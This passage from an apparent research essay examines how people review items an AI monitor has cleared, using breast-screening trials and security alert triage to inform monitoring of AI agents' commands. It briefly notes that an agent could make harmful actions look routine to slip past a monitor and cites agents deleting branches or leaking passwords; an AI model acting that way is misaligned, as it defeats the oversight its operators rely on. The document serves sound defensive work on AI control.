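Deference to the AI may not explain the whole drop. The set also included 14 healthy cases on which the AI had wrongly marked something. Readers who simply followed the AI would have called more of those women back for tests, but the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Some of the additional missed cancers may therefore reflect a general reluctance to call women back in the second round. All the readers worked without the AI first, so we can't separate this reluctance from deference to the AI. They also had limited experience with such tools, as Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation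 Bias*. Even so, a fall of 32 percentage points among experienced mammogram readers is large enough that a company should hesitate before showing reviewers the monitor's verdict first.

The design of the review form also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. When flagging an error also meant typing in the correct value, participants corrected less and accepted more wrong figures. A bonus payment made no meaningful difference. People who were skeptical of AI beforehand caught errors more reliably. If reopening a dismissed item requires a written justification while agreeing takes one click, reviewers will probably agree more often than they should.

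### Crowding out the real alerts

Cleared items can also make reviewers worse at handling the alerts they already have. In the earlier example of a million actions, auto mode blocked 4,100, of which 83 were harmful, or one in 50. If a company that reviews all of these adds the 81,000 actions that were flagged but then cleared, the queue becomes 21 times as long and gains about 10 harmful actions, so only about one item in 900 is harmful.

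If r stayed the same, the reviewers would catch more harm in the long queue. If r fell from 88% to 70%, as it did between the two settings in Evans and colleagues' study, they would catch about 73 harmful actions in the short queue and 65 in the long one. The company would pay for far more review and stop less harm. The long queue does worse whenever r falls by more than about 11% of its original value. That threshold doesn't depend on the assumed base rate, because the ratio of harmful actions in the two piles stays the same. The radiologists' figures come from a different task and a larger change in prevalence, so they only illustrate the risk.

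Shortening a long queue doesn't help much if nearly everything left in it is harmless. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe imagines an AI that removes half of all screening mammograms as healthy. Cancer would appear in only 0.8% of the rest, up from 0.4%. A company that wanted one in 100 of its surfaced items to be harmful would need a ranking that picks out items 78 times as likely to be harmful as the average item that was flagged and then cleared.

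Extra warnings also take time. In the mammogram study, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no AI marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Some of the cases with more marks may have been harder anyway. A company can protect the time it spends on real alerts by putting cleared items in their own queue and setting aside separate time to review them.

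### Small quotas and dedicated reviewers

Several obvious remedies have failed to remove the prevalence effect in the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists making people wait before answering, splitting each image in two, and showing people which areas they hadn't yet looked at. Filming people as they searched improved their overall detection, but they still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones.

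A small fixed quota deals with the decline in attention over a long session. Early on, Anthropic's testers blocked more than three times as large a share of dangerous commands as they did after 50 prompts. A quota also limits how much reviewing people have to do. But harmful items would still be rare. Someone who reviewed 20 random items a week from those that were flagged and then cleared would see a harmful one about every seven and a half years, so the quota has to be filled with items chosen for a reason rather than at random.

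With a small batch, a company could also change the question it asks reviewers. In an experiment described by Becker and colleagues, people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present, and the prevalence effect disappeared. It came back in a later study that added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked really was a target. In baggage screening, this method would stop every passenger. A reviewer of agent actions, however, could pick the most worrying of 20 cleared commands and ask the developer whether they had wanted it. The developer's answer would add new information, so the check wouldn't depend on the reviewer's judgment alone. None of these studies tested the method on agent monitoring, but asking a developer one question per batch is a small burden.

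Dedicated reviewers should also raise r. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study found 70% of the cancers at a prevalence of about 1%, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the radiologists had the training and time to look for one thing, and a reason to care. Kunar and colleagues cite evidence that the decline in vigilance common in laboratory tasks may not occur when professionals read mammograms. In their experiments, volunteers without medical training missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the task. Signing a pledge to do their best did not help them with mammograms.

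Adding more reviewers can backfire if they decide by majority vote. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed more. If each of three reviewers independently catches a harmful item with probability p, the majority catches it with probability

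p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each of three reviewers catches less than half of the harmful items and their misses are independent, a majority vote catches fewer than one reviewer would alone. For example, three reviewers who each caught 13.6% of harmful commands would catch only about 5% by majority vote. They would catch about 36% if any one of them could escalate an item, but they would also raise more false alarms. The 36% figure is optimistic because reviewers who all expect harmless items tend to miss the same harmful ones.

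### Hiding the verdict

In blinded review, the person judges an item before learning what the monitor decided. The mammogram study indirectly supports this, since readers found more of the cancers the AI missed when they worked without it. The researchers didn't test having readers commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Knowing the answer can also make a reviewer more likely to see a cancer. Evans and colleagues note that when radiologists look back at old mammograms from women who later had cancer, estimates of how many cancers the first reader missed range from 10% to 35% and vary with whether the reviewer knows about the later diagnosis.

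If reviewers know that the queue contains only dismissed items, they know the monitor's verdict on each one even when the word "benign" is removed. To hide the verdict, a company would have to mix in items that the monitor flagged. These could be items that other staff have already dealt with, so that no urgent alert is delayed.

The monitor's written reason for clearing an item can help a reviewer spot a mistake, such as a permission that the user never gave, but a blinded reviewer doesn't see it. The tool could delay showing the reason until the reviewer has made an independent judgment. It would first show the command, the user's request and the command's effects, then record the reviewer's judgment, and only afterwards reveal the monitor's verdict and reason. The reviewer could then change their mind, and the company would have a record of how often the monitor's opinion changed the answer.

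### Mixing in known positives

The remedy with the most experimental support is to add known harmful items to the queue, so that reviewers encounter harm more often. Airports in many countries do this with software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and immediately notifies screeners when they spot one. The main purpose of these seeded items here is to keep reviewers looking, though they can also be used to measure how well reviewers perform.

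Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students who searched for letters. In their first experiment, with 102 students, real targets appeared in 10% of 250 trials. Mixing in 50 more trials with known targets raised the share of real targets students found, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A burst of known targets in the middle of the session worked about as well. In the fourth experiment, students looked for two different letters, one of which made up 80% of the known targets. They found 78.9% of the real examples of that letter, up from 70.5% without known targets. For the other letter, the share rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

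The method can increase false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated screening task in which added targets helped people find more tumors but almost tripled their false alarm rate, to 20%. Their ability to tell tumors from healthy tissue did not improve. A 20% false alarm rate would be too high for cancer screening, where a false alarm means more tests for a healthy woman. In a batch of 20 cleared commands, it would mean four unnecessary checks, which a company may well accept.

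Epping and colleagues tested the approach on paid work, in contests on a commercial platform where 290 people labeled white blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. The platform mixed in cells whose correct labels were already known and told people whether they had labeled those correctly. When half of these known cells were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the rest but raised more false alarms.

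The researchers had more success by changing how people answered. Some participants gave a probability that each cell was cancerous, and the researchers then corrected these numbers with the formula

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the stated probability and f is the corrected one. The researchers chose α and β to make the corrected probabilities fit the known cases as well as possible. If α is 1 and β is 1.5, for example, a stated 30% becomes about 66%. They corrected each person's answers, averaged nine people's answers for each cell, and then corrected the averages. When 20% of the known cases were cancerous, the final labels missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and had a false alarm rate of around 3%. Labels built from nine plain yes-or-no answers missed 28%.

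A company could do the same by having reviewers rate how suspicious each cleared item looks, then using known cases to estimate how likely an item that the team rates at, say, 30% is to be harmful. Fitting the formula would take a fair number of known cases, though, and a correction that worked when one cell in five was cancerous may not work when one action in thousands is harmful.

Known cases also draw attention to harms that look like them. In an eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looked more often at shapes resembling the frequent known target, even when no target was there. If a company seeds its review batches only with deleted branches and leaked passwords, its reviewers will probably get better at noticing those, but they may get little or no better at noticing a kind of harm that nobody thought to include.

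## What breast screening shows about rereading what AI called normal

Breast screening programs in several European countries have tried, on a large scale, something close to showing people a monitor's dismissals. An AI system scores each mammogram, radiologists still read many of the exams it called normal, and researchers count the cancers they find and the healthy women they call back for tests. The experiments on attention suggest that people will overlook some of the harm among dismissed cases. The screening data also show how much harm there is to find and how many false alarms the search produces.

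### Gross and net misses

A gross miss is any cancer among the exams the AI dismissed. A net miss is one that a human reader would have caught. Only net misses are a reason to show people the dismissed exams, because a radiologist who looks at an image and sees no cancer has spent time without helping the patient.

Many of the cancers that screening misses leave no visible trace on the mammogram. Studies of these misses look at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers, and the radiologists found visible signs in 31%. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes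 a similar review of 46 cases. The radiologists judged 17% to be plain misses and saw nothing in 41%, while the rest had faint signs that a reader could reasonably have passed over.

*Triage with AI* counts gross and net misses in 114,229 mammograms taken between 2006 and 2023. The researchers scored every exam with Mirai, an open-source model, and worked out what would have happened if radiologists had never seen the exams that scored below a threshold.

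| Share of exams dismissed | Gross misses | Net misses | Exams per net miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 49 | 30 | 1,400 |
| 75% | 223 | 141 | 600 |

At both thresholds, radiologists would have caught about six in ten of the cancers that the AI dismissed. The net misses were also concentrated among the dismissed exams with the highest scores. Exams that scored between the two thresholds made up about half of those dismissed at the higher threshold but contained 111 of the 141 net misses, or about one per 400 exams. A radiologist with time to read only those exams would recover nearly four-fifths of the net misses.

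*Triage with AI* also considers what would happen if radiologists with fewer exams to read found 30% more of the cancers in the exams they still read. In that case, a program could leave 36% of exams unread without missing more cancers overall, but leaving 75% unread would still add 121 missed cancers. The study assumed this 30% improvement and didn't test whether a lighter workload produces it.

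A better test can find some of the cancers that no reader could see on the mammogram. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, some women with clear mammograms but a high AI risk score also had an MRI scan. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that their rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate among similar women who had no scan. Wu and colleagues likewise could see the harm of some commands only by running them. To catch misses of this kind, a company gains more by running a different check than by asking another person to read the same thing.

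### What radiologists found behind a "normal" tag

The largest study of people rereading exams that AI had called normal is PRAIM, which ran inside Germany's national screening program from 2021 to 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analyzed the results for 461,818 women. In the program, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either is suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, and if the suspicion remains, they recall the woman for further tests.

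Radiologists could choose for each exam whether to use software from the company Vara, which tagged the least suspicious exams "normal". They still read the tagged exams. In the AI group, where at least one of the two radiologists used the software, 154,891 exams had the tag. Radiologists sent 8,032 of them to a consensus conference, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. That is about 400 conferences and 95 recalls for each cancer found.

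Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each exam the AI had tagged normal. At that rate, a single reader would spend about 84 hours on these exams per cancer, and two readers would spend about 170 hours between them.

The same software also alerted radiologists when they judged an exam normal but the AI considered it highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds on 1,077. As a result, they recalled 541 women and found 204 cancers.

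| What people looked at | Exams | Recalls | Cancers | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-normal exams, AI software in use | 154,891 | 1,905 | 20 | 95 |
| AI-normal exams, AI software not in use | 107,164 | 1,162 | 25 | 46 |
| Alerts questioning a radiologist's "normal" | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 2.7 |

A recall that began with an alert was about 36 times as likely to find cancer as a recall from the exams tagged normal. Most of that difference comes from selection, since the alerts covered the most suspicious 1.5% of exams and the tag covered the least suspicious 59%, so it doesn't mean that the AI was 36 times better than the radiologists at spotting each other's mistakes. But for a program deciding how to use its radiologists' time, the size of the difference matters more than the reason for it. The median exam with an alert took 99 seconds to read. Even if every one had taken twice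 that long, radiologists would have spent only about 36 minutes reading exams with alerts per cancer found.

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. The second radiologist might have caught some of them, but probably not many. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found about one more cancer per 1,000 women in the AI group than in the control group. That would be about 260 extra cancers, although the estimate is imprecise.

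For each of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected, the AI flagged a mammogram as suspicious and a radiologist cleared it. Nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues single them out for follow-up over two to three years, because the rejections could be either sensible restraint or missed opportunities to detect cancer.

### Did the tag make readers less careful?

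The middle row of the table comes from the control group, in which neither radiologist used Vara's software to report the exam. The AI scored these exams in the background. Radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 exams it classified as normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among the exams classified as normal in their group, but they found 20.

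That is a drop of about 45%, similar to the drop in the UK mammogram experiment described earlier. The PRAIM figures are weaker evidence, because chance could just about explain a gap between counts of 20 and 25, and the groups differed in other ways. Some radiologists looked at the tags in the worklist, read the normal exams in Vara's software and then switched to another program for the rest, so some readers in the control group may have seen the tag too.

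The raw counts don't support Eisemann and colleagues' suggestion that the tag might at least discourage radiologists from recalling healthy women. Radiologists recalled 1.2% of the AI-normal exams in the AI group and 1.1% in the control group. If the tag did make them less careful, the program seems to have missed cancers without sparing women unnecessary tests.

The number of net misses in a pile therefore depends partly on how it is presented to reviewers. If a company labels its dismissed items "benign" and reviewers find few mistakes among them, it can't tell from that result alone whether there were few to find.

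### Leaving the pile unread

Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams the AI called normal. The AI group's adjusted detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. The recall rate would have been 15% lower than the control group's instead of 2.5% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer exams to read.

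On these figures, reading the exams tagged normal added almost nothing except work and recalls. But the simulation could remove only the cancers that radiologists had found, and readers who hadn't seen the tag might have found more. PRAIM has also not yet reported interval cancers, so the number of gross misses is unknown. The simulation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams as before. Cancer would be more than twice as common among those exams, and the research on rare targets suggests this would help radiologists find it. Because radiologists chose when to use the software, the researchers had to replace their original analysis with one that corrects for those choices. Vara employees were among the authors.

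*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes AITIC, a Spanish trial in which 31,301 women had their exams assessed in two ways. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every exam without AI. In the AI strategy, exams that the AI scored as low risk counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. In this paired design, each woman serves as her own comparison, so differences between groups of women can't distort the result.

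The AI strategy cut the reading workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection by 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also raised recalls by 14.8%, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, which exceeded the 5% increase the researchers had set in advance as the limit for judging the strategy no worse on recalls.

The AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, but missed 24 that standard reading found, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial. Of those 24, 11 were among the 19,917 low-risk exams that nobody read under the AI strategy. Radiologists read the other 13 with the AI's help and still missed them. All the gains therefore came from helping people with the suspicious exams. If two people had also read each low-risk exam, the program might have found 239 cancers instead of 228, but this would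 have required nearly 40,000 more readings, plus any resulting recalls.

The 11 cancers were hard to see. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes the AI, reports that 91% were caught by only one of the two standard readers, which fits ten of the 11. An average reader would then have caught about six. One person reading the low-risk pile would therefore find about half of the known misses, and a second would find nearly as many more.

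ScreenPoint compares the 11 cancers with the 54 that radiologists missed without AI. This makes the AI strategy look better than it was, because that strategy missed 24 in total. The 11 also include only net misses. If a low-risk exam contained a cancer that the standard readers also missed, neither strategy found it, and the trial couldn't use interval cancers to compare the strategies because every woman had the benefit of both.

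Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis exams, which build a three-dimensional image from X-rays taken at several angles. The workload reductions for each type of exam imply that the AI dismissed about 9,100 tomosynthesis exams and 10,800 ordinary mammograms. It therefore had about one known miss per 1,000 dismissed tomosynthesis exams and one per 5,400 dismissed mammograms. The numbers are small, but if the pattern held, a screening program with little time could reread only the low-risk tomosynthesis exams. A company could check whether its own monitor's miss rate also differs by type of activity, for example between shell commands and web requests.

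### Keeping one reader

The Swedish MASAI trial used the same AI system and low-risk cutoff as AITIC but was more cautious. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported screening, in which one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk exams and two read the high-risk ones. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists in the AI-supported group found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group, with 44% fewer readings.

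MASAI could also count interval cancers, because each woman was screened either with AI or without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results as 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cancers) and 1.76 without (93 cancers). The trial's press release, republished as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), calls this a 12% reduction, but the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial did establish that AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening, which it had defined as raising the interval cancer rate by less than 20%.

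MASAI is good evidence that a screening program can drop the second reader for most exams. It can't show whether the remaining reader was needed, because a person read every exam in both groups. Gommers says in the press release that the results do not support replacing radiologists with AI. The results don't count against replacement either, because the trial didn't test it.

Radiologists in MASAI saw the AI's risk score before they read the exam. Hernström and colleagues hoped this would create a "beneficial bias" that made readers less likely to recall women with low scores and more likely to recall those with high ones. That may be sensible for running a whole screening program with few false alarms, but it would be a poor choice for a review meant to find the AI's mistakes, because it encourages readers to agree with the AI on the exams under review. Kristina Lång, who led the trial,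 told AuntMinnie in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team now plans to run the AI on the control group's exams and compare how radiologists did on low-risk exams with and without the score.

In Copenhagen's screening program, from November 2021 to the end of 2022, one radiologist read each of 53,438 exams that the AI had scored as low risk. Those readings led to 215 recalls and found 14 cancers, according to Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*. That is about 15 recalls per cancer, compared with 95 in PRAIM's AI group. The Copenhagen radiologists recalled 0.4% of the women with low-risk exams, compared with 1.2% in PRAIM's AI group, yet they found about twice as many cancers per exam read.

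Vejborg's slides suggest a likely reason. All 14 cancers were new lesions or ones that had changed since the woman's last exam, and the radiologists had the earlier images to compare, while the AI did not. Vara's system in PRAIM used earlier images when they were available. The programs differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, but the Danish readers could clearly see changes that the AI could not. If a monitor misses things because it lacks information, giving it that information may be cheaper than paying people to reread everything it clears.

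### The harm of following up

A recalled woman needs at least one more visit, usually for further imaging and sometimes for a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample with a needle. In the United States, more than 3.8 million people are recalled for suspicious findings, and AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* lists anxiety, cost and delay among the consequences. Some patients never come back for the tests. PRAIM's radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans AI had called normal. Of these women, 1,885 did not have cancer, and at least 62 had a biopsy that found no cancer.

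The decision rule given earlier counted this sort of harm as part of c, the cost of a review. Screening data make it possible to separate the two parts:

c ≈ t + f × h

Here t is the effort of reading an item, f is the chance that the reviewer flags a harmless one, and h is the effort of following up that flag. The formula is approximate because it treats every item in the pile as harmless, and only nearly all of them are.

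Vejborg equates one diagnostic work-up with 30 to 50 single readings. Each exam in PRAIM's normal pile takes two readings (t), and about 1.2% of exams lead to a false alarm (f), so false alarms add the equivalent of 0.4 to 0.6 of a reading per exam. Follow-up therefore increases the resources needed to review the pile by about a fifth to a third. This estimate doesn't include the women's anxiety.

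Leaving such exams unread avoids that harm. In a 2024 simulation on 11,592 US mammograms, it cut recalls by 31% and biopsies with benign results by 7%, according to Radiology Business' *Semiautonomous AI shows potential to reduce false positives*. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of actual programs and retrospective studies covering more than a million exams, finds that systems that use AI to sort exams reduced recalls by less, 11% on average.

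Finding a real cancer can also do harm. Some cancers would never have caused symptoms in the patient's lifetime, and finding one, which is called overdiagnosis, leads to treatment she did not need. The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never spread. In PRAIM, the detection rate for DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women with AI, while the rate for invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2. DCIS made up 30% of the cancers found through alerts, compared with 19% of all cancers in the study.

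MASAI is more reassuring. The AI-supported group had 68 in situ cancers compared with 45 in the control group, but none of the increase was in low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind least likely to spread, and about half was in the high-grade kind. Doctors can't tell which women were overdiagnosed, so only longer follow-up can show how many of the additional cancers were worth finding. If finding them early prevents later disease, there should be fewer interval cancers and fewer cancers at the next screening round.

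Reviewers of AI agents could make a similar mistake when they count the violations they find. Suppose a reviewer discovers that an agent deleted a branch without permission, but nobody wanted the branch. The monitor missed a violation, but catching it averted no loss. A company that judges its review by the number of violations found will overestimate the benefit.

### From tumors to AI agents

The paired design may be the most useful part of these trials to borrow. A company could take a few thousand agent sessions, have people review them without seeing the monitor's verdicts, and compare the two sets of decisions. Any harmful action that people caught and the monitor dismissed would be a net miss. The company could also see which kinds of action were missed and whether the reviewers had information the monitor lacked. Since harmful actions are rare, it would need to choose sessions where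 harm is more likely or insert known harmful actions to get a usable number.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers shows the same contrast as PRAIM between AI checking people and people checking AI. The testers approved 910 dangerous commands, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked 800 of them. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. These figures don't account for the burden of false alarms. Even so, a company with limited time for review should probably use its monitor to check people's approvals before it asks people to reread the monitor's.

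False alarms are often easier to resolve for agents than for patients. Asking a developer "did you want this branch deleted?" takes a minute, while a patient may need a biopsy, so a company could tolerate far more than 95 false alarms per catch if it cared only about follow-up. Reading is the larger burden, and an agent's session can take much longer to understand than the 39 seconds that radiologists spent on a normal mammogram. Follow-up becomes disruptive when it means halting an agent in the middle of urgent work or shutting down a production system.

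The screening results are the least reliable guide when someone is trying to evade the monitor. A tumor doesn't change its appearance because radiologists have stopped reading low-risk exams, but an attacker or an agent can make harmful actions look routine. The share of harmful items among those judged benign could then rise after the company stops checking them, and a count made earlier would not reveal the increase. Screening programs also have to watch for changes, such as Vara's three model updates during PRAIM, but not for deliberate evasion by patients.

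Screening programs can also find out later which cancers they missed. A cancer that everyone missed usually grows until it causes symptoms or appears in another test, and a cancer registry can link it to the earlier exam. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 such cancers in patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers. Eight were found as lumps that could be felt, nine on MRI and one by chance on a chest scan, with a median delay of 239 days. Women also return for another mammogram after about two years, which gives the program a second chance to detect a missed cancer.

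Some harm by AI agents is just as sure to be discovered. If an agent deletes a production database, somebody will notice within hours. But if it copies a password to an outside server, the company may never find out, or may discover a resulting break-in months later without connecting it to a command that the monitor cleared.

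## Residual queues: ranked lists of what was cleared

An attack that a company's security tools dismiss can stay hidden for months, so security teams have reason to review the alerts those tools have closed. A residual queue lists these closed alerts in ranked order. Reviewers rarely have time for the whole list, so the ranking determines which alerts they see.

### An alert's path into the queue and back

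A security operations center is a team that watches an organization's computers for attacks. Detection rules raise an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern, and the team then decides whether the alert is real, a step called triage. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites one center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% came from true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business explanation. The paper also cites 2022 research by Alahmadi and colleagues, in which analysts described false positive rates close to 99%.

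Many companies now give some of this work to AI. Suppose a rule fires because a laptop ran an encoded script. The AI finds that the company's software deployment tool started the script and judges the alert not real. In Burrow, a security product from Smikar, the alert then disappears from the tabs that analysts work from. Smikar's *Auditing the AI's Dismissed Alerts* explains how to get it back. One tab lists all dismissed alerts, and a filter returns those the AI dismissed without emailing anyone to the main view.

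Smikar recommends turning this filter on once per shift and reviewing the past 24 hours, or the past seven days if alerts are few. The filter turns off when the page reloads. An analyst who disagrees with a dismissal changes the alert's status, and the system logs the analyst's name, the AI's verdict and the new status. Over time, that log shows which kinds of alert the AI gets wrong.

A shift-by-shift review works if the list is short. At 24,000 alerts a day, one minute on each would take 400 hours. Smikar lets analysts sort and filter the list but doesn't recommend an order, which a large center would need.

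### How many attacks AI triage closes

Elastic, which sells security software, reports that the accuracy of its own AI triage rose from 60% to 92% after it gave the AI more context. Accuracy here means how often the AI's verdict matched the reason an analyst chose when closing the case. Elastic doesn't give a miss rate, and when attacks are rare, accuracy can be high even if the AI misses many of them. Elastic's analysts can also accept the AI's verdict with a single click, so some of the agreement may be deference.

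Independent tests have found high miss rates. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave 1,247 alerts from a simulated company to an AI that could search the company's security records. They tried five ways of organizing the AI's work, from a single quick pass to repeated self-checking. Of the 225 alerts caused by an attack, the AI dismissed 40% under the best approach and 70% under the worst.

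All five approaches used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, but newer models have the same weakness. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested two Gemini models in a simulated network modeled on Google's. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected (31% to 44%). Gemini 4, the stronger model, had the lower figure.

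People miss attacks too. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates from operational data that experienced analysts detect 85% to 90% of real attacks. This compares only loosely with AI, because those analysts usually receive alerts that someone has already judged worth a closer look. *CORTEX* (2025) lists AACT, a system that closes benign alerts by imitating analysts' past decisions, among tools with low miss rates. But if the miss rate is measured against analysts' decisions, an attack that both the analysts and the system dismissed is counted as correctly dismissed.

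Tsegai and colleagues then redesigned the process. One AI agent investigates and commits to a verdict, a second challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent may close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was benign or the investigation was thorough enough. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18% of all alerts to analysts. Only about a dozen of the alerts it sent were harmless.

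That result is less impressive than it looks, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the sample came from two web server rules that never fired on harmless activity. A one-line instruction to escalate everything from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts. The test is still useful for comparing how AI systems investigate, but it can't show that a 3% miss rate is achievable where attacks and harmless activity set off the same rules.

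A company can also prevent some dismissals by sending the highest-risk alerts to analysts before the model sees them, as Canale's recommended system does. About 80% of the detected attacks reached people regardless of what the model decided. The model dismissed none of the rest in three simulated runs, but it dismissed four in three new runs.

### Five alerts in five orders

In this invented example, an AI closed the following five alerts overnight. A second AI system, which didn't see the first one's reasoning, also estimated the chance of harm.

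| Alert | AI's estimate of harm | Possible loss | Second estimate | Similar alerts in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Backup program copies the customer database | 2% | $500,000 | 3% | 90 |
| B. Employee logs in from a new country | 12% | $20,000 | 9% | 40 |
| C. Laptop runs an encoded script | 8% | $50,000 | 45% | 15 |
| D. New program contacts an unknown server | 4% | $30,000 | 10% | 0 |
| E. Contractor's account gains administrator rights | 6% | $300,000 | 8% | 3 |

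An analyst with time for only one of them would see a different alert under each ranking rule.

| Ranking rule | Order |
|---|---|
| Remaining suspicion | B, C, E, D, A |
| Possible severity | A, E, C, D, B |
| Disagreement between the two checkers | C, D, B, E, A |
| Novelty | D, E, C, B, A |
| Suspicion multiplied by severity | E, A, C, B, D |

Ranking by suspicion puts the unusual login first, although it could do the least damage. Ranking by severity puts the same nightly backup first every morning. Multiplying suspicion by severity gives the expected loss. Ranking by that is closest to the decision rule introduced earlier, and it puts the contractor's new rights first, at $18,000.

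Expected loss depends heavily on small probabilities that the AI may have guessed. At 2%, the backup has an expected loss of $10,000 and ranks second. If the true chance is one in 5,000, its expected loss is $100 and it belongs at the bottom. Likewise, if the second opinion's 45% for the encoded script is right, that alert's expected loss is $22,500 and it should come first.

### Which rankings find attacks

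In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) compared several ranking rules on eight sets of alerts. They scored each rule by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen false alert. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5.

| Ranking rule | Average AUROC | Lowest and highest |
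|---|---|---|
| Severity level of the detection rule | 0.72 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Rarity of the alert type within a day | 0.48 | 0.02 to 0.99 |
| Number of alerts on the same machine or address within a minute | 0.81 | 0.33 to 1.00 |
| Variety of alert types on it within an hour | 0.87 | 0.53 to 1.00 |
| Weighted combination, including regularity | 0.92 | 0.73 to 1.00 |

Ranking by severity helped on average but was close to useless on three of the eight sets. In one set with 51 attack alerts among 1,819, the top tenth by severity contained about eight of the 51, when chance would give five. The combined ranking put 50 of them in its top tenth. Uetz and colleagues set its weights using the other seven sets, so the ranking had not been tuned to the alerts it sorted.

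Ranking alerts by rarity did no better than chance overall because many attacks set off the same rule repeatedly, which makes their alerts common. It worked almost perfectly in the set where attacks were rarest, but did worse than chance in the set where they were next rarest. Rarity is therefore risky as the only ranking method, though it may catch things that other methods miss.

These scores come from complete alert streams, mostly from test networks with simulated users, but a residual queue contains only what a monitor has already cleared. If the monitor used severity to decide what to escalate, it will already have escalated most of the severe attacks, and severity will be less useful for ranking what remains.

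A trained model doesn't necessarily rank better than a simple count. *CT0* (2026) describes a test on 47,064 groups of alerts, of which reviewers could look at a quarter. The model's ranking kept 6.0% of the groups that contained attacks, far below the quarter expected from a random choice. Ranking by the number of alerts in each group kept 42.4%. The model had only the type of alert and a rough count to work with.

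In Tsegai and colleagues' test, disagreement between checkers was a good way to find attacks among dismissed alerts. The best single approach dismissed 91 attack alerts, and at least one of the other four approaches escalated 65 of those. Going by their totals, a queue of every alert that the best approach dismissed and another escalated would hold about 207 alerts, nearly a third of them attacks. Of the roughly 905 alerts that all five dismissed, only 3% were attacks.

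This is encouraging because all five approaches used the same model, and models often share their confident errors. But two of the four extra opinions alone used 12 times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, as the original verdict. The extra opinions also have to be separate. When one approach had the model review its own verdicts in the same session, it corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into errors.

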